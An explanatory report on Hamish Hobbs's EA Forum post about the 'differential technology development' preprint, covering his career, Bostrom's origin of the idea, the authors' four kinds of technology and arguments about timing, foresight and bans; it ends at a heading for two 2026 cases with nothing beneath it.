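# Hamish Hobbs's EA Forum posts on technology risk and AI governance

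## Who Hamish Hobbs is and what the Forum posts contain

Hamish Hobbs is a policy adviser who works on the governance of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies. He has advised the Australian and British governments and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, and he did research at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He has published one post on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) and two long comments on other people's threads there. The Forum is a public discussion site for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them worry about catastrophes that new technology could cause, and Hobbs's post addresses that worry.

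The post went up on 12 September 2022. It introduces *Differential technology development* (2022), a preprint (a paper made public before peer review) by Sandbrink, Hobbs and three colleagues. The term means reducing risk by changing when technologies arrive relative to one another.

One of the two comments proposes a way for a charitable fund to handle conflicts of interest among the people who decide on its grants. Hobbs was responding to a draft policy in *Request for Feedback*, a thread that Habryka, a member of the fund's committee, opened on 5 February 2020. The other comment is careers advice and doesn't concern technology risk. A philosophy major asked whether a law degree or a master's in public policy was the better route into Australian policy work, and Hobbs answered that neither was necessary. He wrote that the Australian Public Service often hires people with only a bachelor's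 degree, and that after that their performance counts for much more than their qualifications. He suggested applying to graduate programmes straight away, and said his impression was that departments most wanted policy generalists to have skills in economics. In both comments, Hobbs draws on his own years in the Australian civil service.

The post had 65 points by April 2026 and no comments by August of that year, although Sandbrink and colleagues had asked for feedback in their opening lines. The lack of comments is probably weak evidence about interest in the subject, since a Forum post on the same idea from July 2022 has eight comments and a slightly lower score. The five authors had gathered criticism before they published. They thank eight people by name, along with those who attended work-in-progress meetings at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI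 (GovAI).

### Career

Hobbs earned a BA and a BSc at the University of Western Australia, according to The Org's *Hamish Hobbs* profile. He advised the Prime Minister in Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and worked on international policy in the UK government's Office for AI. He was also a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he studied the governance of emerging technologies and long-term risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Institute in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, especially the risk of extinction, and the University of Oxford closed it in 2024.

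Hobbs began working for the OECD in November 2021, according to The Org. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors who want to reduce catastrophic risks, employed him and placed him in the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit. According to Longview's *Hamish Hobbs* profile, he led a project there on how the OECD could help its member and partner states manage long-term, extreme risks. The OECD's *Hamish Hobbs* profile describes a wider role that also included AI policy, biotechnology and cooperation between national regulators.

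Hobbs no longer holds the Longview job. By April 2026, GovAI's *Hamish Hobbs* page listed him as a GovAI affiliate and as Director of AI Policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR). CLTR is an independent think tank. Its mission, as stated in CETaS and CLTR's *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), is to transform global resilience to extreme risks. The OECD's website still showed the Longview job in January 2026, so either he had moved recently or the OECD had not updated the page.

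Hobbs had been advising the OECD for about ten months when he posted about the preprint. Sandbrink and colleagues note that he did most of his work on the paper before that, while the Future of Humanity Institute was funding him, and the preprint lists the Institute as his affiliation. The paper is Oxford research and carries no OECD endorsement.

### Bostrom's idea

The five authors credit the concept to Bostrom and cite his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Nielsen (2024) traces the term, "though of course not the concept", to Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which are risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom wrote "technological" where the five authors usually write "technology", but the meaning is the same. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress* entry, Bostrom offered an alternative to the view, which some people had drawn from such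 risks, that technological progress as a whole should slow down. Since technology can lower risk as well as raise it, he proposed that policy treat technologies differently according to their effects.

Bostrom began his 2002 argument by conceding that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop people from developing it. Convergence Analysis, a research group, quotes this concession at length in an April 2020 explainer. Bostrom reasoned that the world has many autonomous powers and limited surveillance, and that a ban would be especially hard to enforce completely if a technology needs no rare materials or large factories. But he thought people could still influence how fast each technology develops, and potentially the order in which technologies appear. He therefore recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial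 ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

A Forum user collected Bostrom's examples in *Differential technological development* (2020). In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted more research into vaccines, antiviral and antibacterial drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and he wanted to delay biological weapons as much as possible. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could acquire offensive capabilities, because a technology that many already share is extremely hard to contain. He classed developments that help attackers and defenders equally as neutral for security, except for work by countries "we identify as responsible", because he counted their lead over potential enemies as an advantage.

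The advice depends heavily on the forecast behind it, as Bostrom's treatment of superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field) shows. In 2002 he wanted superintelligence early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that once it existed it could help with other dangers. It would speed up nanotechnology so much that the gap between the first dangerous self-replicating machines and adequate defences would be shorter, whereas nanotechnology, if it came first, would do little to make superintelligence safer. This assumes that waiting would not itself reduce the danger from superintelligence. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon accepted Bostrom's principle but started from a different assumption and emphasised preparing first. In a passage that Convergence Analysis also quotes, they recommended that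 progress on AI safety outpace progress on AI capability, so that safe superhuman systems come before arbitrary ones.

By 2014 Bostrom was defending the idea against the objection that it was futile. In *Superintelligence*, he imagines a policymaker who proposes to cut funding for a field because of what it might eventually lead to. Scientists protest that the cut is pointless because someone will develop any technology that is feasible and powerful enough. Bostrom called the assumption behind this protest the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

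His reply holds even if the conjecture is true. Even if a technology is bound to come, it still matters "when it is developed, by whom, and in what context", and funders and governments can affect all of these. He also noticed that researchers almost never use the futility argument against an increase in their own funding, although it would apply just as well. He considered two explanations, self-serving bias and national self-interest. In the second, a technology might bring a small benefit B to its inventors and their country and a larger harm H to everybody. A fairly altruistic person might still build it, reasoning that H will happen regardless and their own country may as well get B. This reasoning fails if holding back would delay the technology long enough to reduce H, for instance because a defence arrives in the meantime, and Bostrom's case for attending to timing rests on that possibility.

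In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) he described the principle as a strategy of slowing dangerous and harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks "posed by nature or by other technologies". On this wording, a defence against a natural pandemic or an asteroid qualifies for acceleration even if it does nothing about a man-made threat.

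### How differential progress is broader

Other writers have placed differential technology development within broader categories. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that a good outcome from advanced AI also depends on first solving certain problems in decision theory and the theory of value, and they called their broader category differential intellectual progress. Convergence Analysis proposed a still broader category, differential progress, which it defined as "prioritizing risk-reducing developments over risk-increasing developments" of any kind. The spread of democracy to a country where people already know about it could count if it reduces risk, even though it requires no invention.

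None of these categories covers everything worth doing. Convergence Analysis points out that handing out bednets to prevent infant deaths may do a great deal of good without much effect on catastrophic risk. Delaying a hugely beneficial technology that is very slightly risky would count as differential progress but could still be a mistake.

Writers disagree about how narrowly Bostrom meant "technology". Convergence Analysis read him as using the word in its ordinary sense, which leaves out philosophical insights and political institutions. The EA Forum entry cites later texts in which he used it far more loosely, to include methods, techniques and principles of institutional design in 2009 and even ideologies and memes in 2019. Under a definition that broad, differential technology development is roughly the same as differential progress. The broad reading fits those later texts but not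 the 2002 paper, in which Bostrom recommended peace and international cooperation as "developments outside technology". That phrase makes sense only if he was using the word narrowly at the time.

Sandbrink and colleagues leave this question partly open, which matters for the post. They considered calling their principle "differential progress" but decided against it. They also see merit in either defining technology broadly, as in the 2009 wording they quote from Bostrom, or extending the concept to other kinds of development. But their definitions and categories deal with technologies, so the narrow sense is the better one to assume.

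### What the five authors wanted to add

By 2022 people had been discussing the idea for twenty years, but only within what the authors called "a limited community", which included the EA Forum. The authors aimed to explore the concept thoroughly, make it accessible to researchers and policymakers outside that community, and find out in which settings anyone could realistically put it into practice. As far as they knew, theirs was the first academic article to attempt a comprehensive statement of the principle.

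That claim is plausible if kept as narrow as they made it. Bostrom's 2002 treatment was one section of a longer paper, and Muehlhauser and Salamon's was a recommendation within a book chapter. Much of the remaining discussion appeared on blogs and forums. Economists have a related literature on "directed technical change", which examines why innovation goes in one direction rather than another. A commenter on the Convergence Analysis explainer brought it up, citing a 2002 paper by Daron Acemoglu, though according to the commenter it has mostly dealt with wage inequality. The authors could fairly claim to be first on risk, but academics had studied the direction of innovation well before them.

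To reach the wider audience, they addressed the field of responsible innovation, where people study how to steer new technologies towards socially good outcomes and advise funders, companies and governments. People in this field typically ask researchers to think about a project's consequences while it can still change course, and to involve the people it will affect. Sandbrink and colleagues argue that this work has so far focused largely on shaping one technology at a time. Reviewers who work this way might make a new technique safer, but they could easily miss that developing a different technology sooner would remove much of the danger. Sandbrink and colleagues want governments and other funders to consider their whole technology portfolio, meaning all the technologies they support or regulate, and to ask how these affect one another's risks. For that purpose, they sort technologies into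 four kinds by their effect on risk.

They also chose the name with their audience in mind. Their leading alternatives were "differential progress" and "responsible innovation sequencing", but they kept a version of Bostrom's term because they thought it best fit the responsible innovation literature. In their 2024 journal article, they call the idea "risk-sensitive innovation" instead.

Hobbs published the post under his own name on behalf of the group, and it uses "we" throughout. Jonas Sandbrink, the first author, was a doctoral researcher at Oxford funded by Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. The other co-authors were Jacob Swett of altLabs, Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Anders Sandberg of the Oxford Martin School. The preprint is dated 8 September 2022, four days before the post, and was last revised in December 2023. Apart from the note on his funding,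 the post does not distinguish Hobbs's contribution from those of the other four, so its arguments belong to all five authors.

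## Four kinds of technology and why their order matters

In the post, Sandbrink and colleagues list nine claims from their paper. Together the claims make an argument with four premises:

1. Some technologies reduce the risks that other technologies create.
2. The total harm depends partly on when these technologies arrive relative to one another.
3. People can sometimes anticipate a technology's effects, or identify them in time to act.
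4. Governments, funders and companies can sometimes change when a technology arrives.

The conclusion is that funders and regulators should consider the timing of technologies across their whole portfolio, and that they may do good by delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing those that reduce it.

Sandbrink and colleagues worded this conclusion cautiously, and their premises would not support a bolder one. If people can only sometimes foresee a technology's effects or change when it arrives, it makes sense to look for opportunities to do so, but no general rule follows about holding risky technologies back. The December 2023 revision of the preprint made this clearer by calling the approach "one lens" for generating options, which governments would then have to weigh more broadly. The revised abstract also has "delay or halt" where the 2022 version has only "delay", and *Risk-sensitive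 innovation*, the 2024 journal article, keeps the new wording. Halting a technology goes beyond changing the order, because society loses its benefits permanently instead of getting them later.

### The definitions

To make the first premise precise, the authors define four kinds of technology. Most of the examples below come from a 2024 book chapter by one of the five, Anders Sandberg, with the subtitle *Speeding up to slow down disasters?*

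| Kind | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Harms society through "insidious harm" or the potential to cause a catastrophe | Fossil-fuel power plants, nuclear weapons |
| Safety | Reduces or prevents harm by modifying a risk-increasing technology | Carbon capture, permissive action links |
| Defensive | Reduces the risk from a risk-increasing technology without modifying it | Encryption that quantum computers cannot break |
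| Substitute | Achieves similar benefits to a risk-increasing technology with less risk | Low-emission energy, non-viral vaccine delivery |

Carbon capture removes carbon dioxide from a power plant's exhaust. Permissive action links, which date from the 1960s, are locks that stop people from using a nuclear weapon without the right code. Both change the risky technology itself, whereas low-emission energy sources such as solar power replace fossil fuels. The vaccine example comes from work on animal diseases, where scientists have proposed vaccines that a virus would carry from animal to animal. This would immunise wild populations cheaply, but it would release an engineered virus that spreads by itself. Sandberg suggests that non-viral delivery could do the same with less risk, though people would presumably have to reach far more of the animals themselves.

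Encryption is one of Sandberg's clearest examples of the whole strategy. Powerful quantum computers will be able to break nearly all current encryption, so the US National Security Agency, Google and others have been racing to adopt methods that can withstand them. He doesn't classify these methods, but they fit the definition of defensive technology because they protect against quantum computers without changing them.

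The definition of a risk-increasing technology does not include benefits. A coal plant could do more good than harm and still fit the definition, so the label alone is no reason to delay a technology. The other three labels describe how one technology relates to another, and a single technology can have more than one label. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), for example, were already a risk-increasing technology when manufacturers adopted them as a substitute for ammonia in refrigerators. Nielsen mentions that this switch reduced risk but did not eliminate it. CFCs turned out to damage the ozone layer, and Sandberg lists the replacements for such chemicals among his good examples of substitutes.

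### Cases on the boundary

Sandberg classes seat belts, crumple zones, safety glass and airbags as defensive because they add features without changing the car's basic technology. This is hard to reconcile with the definitions. A crumple zone is part of the car's body, which manufacturers have to redesign to include one. Carbon capture equipment is also added to a plant that burns fuel much as before, yet Sandberg counts it as a safety technology. The classification depends on whether "the car" means the basic machine or the finished product, which the definitions don't specify.

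It may be more useful to ask whose cooperation a technology needs. Seat belts are a safety technology on this test because carmakers have to fit them. Similarly, armed forces have to put the locks on their own weapons. A vaccine, by contrast, can protect people without any help from whoever releases the pathogen. This matters to funders because funding research achieves little if the people who control the risky technology don't want the result. Permissive action links had this problem. According to Sandberg, the military resented the locks, was slow to install them even after they became mandatory, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

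AI alignment, which tries to give AI systems goals compatible with human flourishing, is a safety technology by either test, because its methods modify the system they make safe and the system's developers have to use them. Physically isolating a machine, as factories do with industrial robots, is closer to a defence. Sandberg thinks isolation is less promising for capable AI because it rules out many of the most valuable uses, such as self-driving vehicles. But alignment's need for developers to cooperate is a weakness. As Nielsen points out, solving the problem for one AI system does not solve it for the systems other people build.

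In his vaccine example, Sandberg adds that if scientists do use viral delivery, methods that make the modifications non-heritable would be "a good substitute". By the post's definitions, these methods would be a safety technology rather than a substitute, since they modify the risky technology and leave it in use.

Nielsen's main criticism of differential technology development is that well-informed people disagree about which technologies are defensive. His first example is a nuclear force that can survive an attack and retaliate. It could devastate another country, but its purpose is to deter others from using nuclear weapons. Critics of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme argued that a missile shield, though it looks purely defensive, would make a country more likely to strike first because it would be safe from retaliation. Even vaccines can help an attacker who immunises one population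 and infects another, although Nielsen thinks vaccines reduce risk overall. People also disagree about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Some see it as a way to limit climate change, while Bostrom has warned against forms that would let individuals drastically alter the climate on their own.

*Beyond defensive technology*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, proposes that in cases like these a technology is offensive if it encourages a pre-emptive strike and defensive if it enables retaliation. By that rule, Nielsen's retaliatory force is defensive, and the missile shield is offensive if the critics were right. The rule is less helpful with laboratory accidents or terrorists, where neither side is deciding whether to strike first. It also conflicts with the post's definitions, under which a retaliatory force is risk-increasing because it could cause a catastrophe.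 Since the force might still make war less likely, a funder would need to estimate its net effect rather than rely on the label.

Some defences reduce the risk to their owners by moving it to other people. In *Thinking Out Loud*, a thread on the Summer of Protocols forum, a reader of the paper observes that flood barriers can increase erosion on neighbouring land and that SUVs shift danger onto smaller cars. The definitions don't specify whose risk has to fall. Counting the harm to everybody would deal with the SUV, but the reader also raises a problem with incentives. A country with good defences, even something as ordinary as air conditioning, might pursue more aggressive development because it is less exposed to the consequences. (Strictly, a flood barrier is a defensive technology only if a technology contributes to the flood, for instance by warming the climate. The authors' definition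 covers only risks from other technologies, while Bostrom's 2019 wording also covered natural ones.)

Substitutes bring risks of their own. *The low-carbon risk society* describes twelve trade-offs between risks for each of solar energy, electric vehicles and energy-efficiency retrofits. Some of these trade-offs replace one danger with another, and some transfer a danger to different people. Saying that a substitute carries "less risk" is therefore a judgement about the total, across harms that are difficult to compare. The trade-offs don't mean that fossil fuels are safer.

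These cases don't refute the first premise, which requires only that some technologies reduce the risks of others. Nielsen himself accepts flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering as clear examples. A strategy that relied on defences alone would need a much stronger premise. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers whether defensive technologies could protect a world with little regulation of AI, and gives a pessimistic assessment because they would have to block every kind of weapon of mass destruction. It accepts that they might avert some of the risks.

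### Methods and institutions as technology

Sandbrink and colleagues are open to a broad definition of technology that includes methods and institutions. The definition comes from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), where he was explaining long-term economic growth and did not need to sort technologies by risk.

Under the broad definition, the inspection system of a weapons treaty could be a safety technology. Sandberg comes close to this view when he counts tools for monitoring compliance as safety technologies. He also recommends research into better screening of online DNA orders, so that suppliers catch customers who want material for a dangerous pathogen. Screening software is an ordinary technology, but it protects nobody unless suppliers use it, and a legal duty to screen might achieve more than better software. A funder who adopts the broad definition can compare the two directly.

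The disadvantage is that safety and defensive technologies become even harder to tell apart. A speed limit seems defensive because it doesn't change the car, but it does change how people use cars. The principle also becomes almost the same as differential progress.

### Why the order matters

The second premise holds only if delaying a safer technology makes it less effective or lets something go wrong in the meantime. Sandberg gives several reasons to think that technologies that arrive early have lasting effects. They attract investment, shape public attitudes, set technical standards and influence regulation. They can also gain so many users that later rivals, even safer ones, struggle to compete. Timing also matters within a single project. Engineers say that security should be "built in, not bolt-on", and Sandberg writes that safety technologies often become ineffective when added late.

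He also argues that the order is often a matter of chance. Some technologies depend on earlier ones, since a telegraph needs electricity and a telescope needs clear glass. But many develop slowly and independently of one another, and some ideas, such as the visual signalling with semaphore he cites, go a long time before anybody invests in them.

Sandberg imagines two histories with a better order. In one, people invent vaccines before they begin long sea voyages, which prevents the massive pandemics in the New World. In the other, they build space rockets before nuclear weapons, so humanity might have settlements beyond Earth by the time a nuclear war is possible. The second is doubtful, because a world with rockets could deliver nuclear weapons as soon as it built them. The first is more persuasive, but a footnote of Sandberg's complicates it. Chinese records document inoculation against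 smallpox in 1549, and the practice may have begun several centuries earlier. If it did, a partial defence existed before Columbus sailed but hadn't reached the people who needed it, so the date that matters is when a defence comes into wide use.

For a risky technology, too, the date of use can matter more than the date of invention. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Allan Dafoe (another of the five authors) and two colleagues, models rival states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they have learned to minimise its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, that state holds off deploying unless it catches up with the leader.

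### An invented example

To illustrate the second premise with invented numbers, suppose that a risky technology arrives in year 10 and a defence against it in year 15. The chance of disaster is 2% in each year between the two arrivals and zero afterwards. The chance of getting through *n* years of the gap safely is 0.98ⁿ, so the cumulative risk is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This is about 9.6% for the five-year gap and would be about 4.0% for a two-year gap.

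| Policy | Risky technology arrives | Defence arrives | Gap in years | Cumulative risk | Years of benefits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 9.6% | 0 |
| Advance the defence by three years | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 | 4.0% | 0 |
| Delay the risky technology by three years | Year 13 | Year 15 | 2 | 4.0% | 3 |
| Same delay, which sets the defence back 18 months | Year 13 | Mid-year 16 | 3.5 | 6.8% | 3 |
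| Same delay, which sets the defence back three years | Year 13 | Year 18 | 5 | 9.6% | 3 |

Advancing the defence and delaying the risky technology both cut the risk by about 5.6 percentage points, but advancing the defence takes resources to speed up the research, while delay means losing three years of the risky technology's benefits. If a year of benefits is worth the same whenever it comes, the delay is worthwhile only if the disaster would be at least as bad as losing about 53 years of benefits (3 divided by 0.0565). For most technologies, a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity would easily be that bad, but an ordinary industrial accident would not.

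The benefits can be large. Clancy, in *When technology goes bad*, notes that the return on research and development has generally been very good. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the interests of people who already exist and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. On that view delay leads to deaths, and he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He still often favours a brief pause before full deployment, after moving quickly to the capability, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

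Delay also gives people time to learn whether the technology is dangerous, a benefit the table leaves out. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that can expand a technology but never reverse the expansion. People learn about the dangers both by expanding the technology and by waiting. The regulator may know less than the firm, and the firm may care too little about harm to others. In this model, society gets the best worst-case guarantee from a cap on how fast the firm can expand, which the regulator adjusts as information comes in. The result still holds when a harmful technology can become safe over time, even if large-scale harms are harder to mitigate. Such a cap can preserve some of the technology's benefits during the wait, whereas the delay in the table gives up all of them for three years.

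In the last row of the table, holding back the risky technology delays the defence equally, so the gap stays at five years, the risk stays at 9.6%, and society loses three years of benefits without becoming safer. Quantum-safe encryption mostly avoids this problem because researchers can develop it before powerful quantum computers exist, but AI alignment may not. Nielsen reports that AI companies often say they need to build better systems to make progress on alignment. He thinks they are right about alignment as people usually define it, though he expects the better systems to be destabilising. Work on a defence can also bring the danger forward, and if it brings both forward equally, the risk doesn't fall. Nielsen has argued that some alignment and safety work has plausibly brought superintelligence closer.

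The example also assumes a perfect defence. If the defence only halved the yearly risk to 1%, the cumulative risk over the technology's first twenty years would be about 22% with a five-year gap and 20% with a two-year gap. A better defence would reduce the risk far more than an earlier one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) compares the time between important changes in AI with the time needed to respond to them, and cautions that a slower response doesn't prove that safeguards are inadequate. Existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or developers may wait for better controls before deploying it.

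The 2% figure treats the danger as a state risk, which builds up year after year. Some dangers come mainly from a single transition, such as switching on the first superintelligent system. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that Bostrom calls this a step risk and the philosopher Toby Ord calls it a transition risk. If the whole danger lies in that one step, cutting the gap from five years to two achieves nothing, because the safety method has to be ready before the step. Delay can then be very valuable, but only up to a point. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk* (2022) assumes that each further year of alignment research reduces the risk by less than the year before. Eventually, another year of delay increases the total risk, because the research no longer offsets the chance that somebody creates another dangerous technology in that time, such as self-replicating nanotechnology.

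## Whether effects can be foreseen and timing changed

In the invented example, the funder knew in advance when each technology would arrive and how dangerous the gap between them would be. Real funders have to estimate both. The third premise is about how well they can do this, and the fourth is about whether they can then change the timing. In *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that foreseeing effects and changing timing are "sometimes viable". That may not be enough, because the argument needs both premises to be true of the same technology at the same time.

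### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who wrote *The Social Control of Technology*, gave a reason to doubt that this happens often. While a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, businesses and users depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, called the Collingridge dilemma, is well known in the field of responsible innovation. Genus and Stirling review it in light of that field's concerns about responsibility and accountability in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

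*Social Control of Technological Risks* accepts that the conditions for knowing a technology's risks conflict with the conditions for controlling them, but finds that this dilemma is more severe for some issues than for others. Risk management has tended to work better, and to cause less controversy, where people understand how the risk arises, even if the technology is new.

Sandbrink and colleagues also addressed the second half of the dilemma. They wrote in the post that their approach may be useful "even late in the diffusion of some harmful technologies", after many people have started using them. By then the harm is well known, and a funder can support a substitute or a defence without first gaining control over the harmful technology. Low-emission energy, their main example, became a major effort long after the world came to depend on coal and oil. This approach works for harm that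 builds up slowly, but is little help with a technology that could cause a catastrophe the first time somebody misuses it.

### When foresight fails and when it is easier

Sandberg gives a Soviet example of failed foresight. In the 1960s the engineer Pyotr Ufimtsev was working on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him that this had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it openly. American engineers translated his book and used it in the US stealth bomber project. According to War on the Rocks, his theory let designers calculate how edges scatter radar waves, so they could shape an aircraft to send the reflections away from the receiver.

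The censors' mistake may reflect the Soviet military more than the limits of foresight. War on the Rocks also reports that Ufimtsev and his institute tried applying the theory to aircraft, and that the military still showed no interest. If so, some specialists had seen the theory's use. This account relies mainly on interviews that Ufimtsev gave in 2016, about fifty years later, so it may be biased in his favor.

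Inventors can be just as wrong about the effects of their inventions. When Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim replied that it would make war impossible. People still disagree about whether some technologies, such as the internet and human enhancement, are good overall.

Sandberg replies that unreliable foresight can still be useful. It is fairly obvious, for example, that solar power is roughly good and that a new, long-lived environmental toxin is roughly bad. He thinks anticipation is easier when the risk follows from a technology's defining features. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than conventional weapons, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Gain-of-function research can involve deliberately making a potential pandemic pathogen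 more transmissible, so the danger of an accident is clear from the description. Ufimtsev's theory had no such feature, because nothing in the mathematics of diffraction indicates a military use.

Gradual improvement also makes a technology's effects easier to foresee, because people can extrapolate from earlier versions. Sandberg extrapolated from what older language software could do and expected large language models to enable new scams and disinformation. Similarly, the falling cost of reading DNA suggests that keeping a genome private will eventually be almost impossible.

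Finally, if a technology spreads slowly or unevenly, people can observe its effects and develop remedies, as they did with cars. But because this requires learning from accidents, it suits technologies whose early accidents are small, not a pathogen that could spread worldwide from a single release.

Sandberg is less confident about general-purpose technologies, whose effects he calls unpredictable and often mixed. This is a problem for the post's suggestion that the approach may be particularly promising for artificial intelligence. One possible solution is to forecast what a remedy will do without trying to forecast the overall effect of AI. Sandberg thinks people disagree less about what makes things safer than about a technology's consequences. Nielsen's examples of disputed defences, such as missile shields, suggest that this is not true in general, but it is plausible for narrow remedies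 such as better screening of DNA orders.

To judge remedies, Sandberg adopts three conditions from work by Sarewitz and Nelson on when technology can solve a social problem:

- The technology acts directly on the cause of the problem.
- People can assess its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria.
- Research improves a standard technical core that already exists.

A new vaccine made by a proven method does well on all three. AI alignment does worse, at least on the second, because people who disagree about how an AI system should behave will also disagree about whether a method has worked.

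### Whatever can be built will be

Bostrom answered a familiar objection to the fourth premise, that people will eventually build whatever they can, by arguing that the date still matters. Some of Sandberg's examples show how much dates can vary. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and the manufacturing precision of his time was probably good enough to build it, but it took until 1991 for engineers to build most of it. If a feasible machine can go unbuilt for more than 160 years, feasibility alone doesn't determine when a technology arrives. But few people were eager to buy Babbage's machine, and a technology that rich companies or armies want will be much harder to delay.

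Sandberg reviews attempts to ban or restrict technologies and finds three factors that affect whether these attempts succeed. The examples in this table are his, but he doesn't assign each one to a factor.

| Factor | Bans tend to hold | Bans tend to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The technology needs large, expensive facilities, or its use is obvious (nuclear weapons) | People can develop it cheaply and out of sight (encryption software) |
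| Demand | Few people want it (human reproductive cloning) | Many people have strong reasons to get it (recreational drugs) |
| Control | One body can decide and enforce (consumer digital audio tape, which the content industry restricted) | Many regulators, developers or customers are involved (embryonic stem cell research) |

Some of the successes are weak evidence. A 1977 convention banned military weather modification when the technology was unreliable, and nobody has made it militarily useful since, so the ban may have prevented very little. The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons is better evidence, because the Red Cross thought production and proliferation were about to begin. But weapons developers have since produced lasers that dazzle people or blind equipment, which may partly circumvent the protocol.

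None of the bans was completely effective, and Sandberg considers this a bad sign if somebody could one day develop a world-ending technology cheaply. But the fourth premise requires only that a technology can be delayed, and an imperfect ban can do that. Bans also affect research and commercial sales more than they affect the technology itself, because most researchers work openly and want funding, and businesses avoid legal trouble.

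That sensitivity can do damage. Drug laws drastically reduced scientific research into the banned drugs, while criminals kept inventing new drugs and better ways to make them. A badly designed ban on a dangerous technology could likewise drive out the people studying its risks and leave only developers who ignore the law.

### The need for coordination

In a passage of the preprint that a reader quotes in *Thinking Out Loud*, Sandbrink and colleagues concede that delaying a technology or making it safer may be difficult unless a single actor, or a handful that coordinate, leads progress on it. Funders in a crowded field may therefore have to rely on defences and substitutes instead. Sandbrink and colleagues think coordination through international organisations may have the most leverage for technologies that affect global power. The reader also sees a conflict between safety and decentralisation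 that becomes more obvious as the risks grow, because efforts to slow AI down rely on large and powerful institutions.

Sandberg uses the unilateralist's curse to explain why the number of groups matters. Suppose that releasing a new organism would be a mistake, and that each of *n* well-meaning groups has an independent chance *p* of wrongly deciding to release it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, an invented figure, the chance is about 40% with ten groups and 92% with fifty.

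The same arithmetic favours speeding up good technologies, because a useful project may need only one funder to judge it correctly, while restraint requires every group to judge correctly. If each of ten funders has a 20% chance of recognising a valuable defence, the chance that at least one of them pays for it is about 89%. This calculation assumes that funders judge independently, but real funders talk to one another and share assumptions. And if a funder mistakes a dangerous technology for a defence, the curse applies to the funding too.

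### Speeding technologies up

Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought the nuclear bomb and the moon landing forward by at least a decade. He doesn't recommend them as models, because each was part of an arms race and used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

Solar power is a more useful precedent because people developed it deliberately as a substitute for fossil fuels. The price of a solar module falls by about 20% each time the total volume ever shipped doubles, a pattern called Swanson's law. If total shipments grow from *x*₀ to *x*, the price changes from *P*₀ to

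*P* = *P*₀ × 0.8^(log₂(*x*/*x*₀)).

Halving the price therefore takes about 3.1 doublings. The example supports the fourth premise because the formula does not include time. If total shipments double every three years, the price halves in about nine years. If subsidies for buyers shorten the doubling time to two years, the price halves in about six.

The calculation assumes that shipments cause the price to fall, but some of the causation runs the other way because cheaper modules sell better. Sandberg also mentions that survivorship bias could explain such curves, since technologies that failed to get cheaper may drop out of the data. Judging by solar power, sustained support can probably make a substitute arrive sooner, but solar took decades, and other technologies may respond less.

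Funding may achieve more in neglected fields, because the first studies of a new area often produce a lot of knowledge, while each later advance takes more work. A funder who wants a defence to arrive sooner might therefore do better to look for understudied ones than to add to a popular programme. Sandberg adds that new funding is politically easier than restriction, because researchers welcome new money and resist cuts to their field.

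In his doctoral thesis, *Panoptic dual-use management* (2023), Sandbrink suggests that funders use the risk of misuse as a tiebreaker between projects on the brink of getting funded. This would give researchers a reason to propose safer projects. He also sketches a system of tiered risk scores for virology. Little is lost by using a tiebreaker because the competing projects are about equally good in other respects. The effect on timing is probably modest, since a rejected team can apply elsewhere.

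### Peer-reviewed support

Before the post was published, critics of existential-risk research had complained that no peer-reviewed evidence supported making differential technological development a cornerstone of existential-risk policy. They said they took no position on the strategy itself, but one reader objected that they should at least have addressed the most obvious arguments for it.

Sandbrink and colleagues answered part of the complaint in 2024 by publishing a scholarly case for the idea in *Science and Public Policy*, a peer-reviewed journal. But the critics wanted evidence that the strategy could support a whole policy on existential risk. Sandbrink and colleagues still claim in their abstract only that foresight and intervention are "sometimes viable", which falls well short of making the approach a cornerstone of such a policy.

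### Two cases from 2026

Two events in 2026 provide further evidence on foresight and timing. Neither appears in the post or in Sandberg's chapter, so this application of their idea is the report's own.

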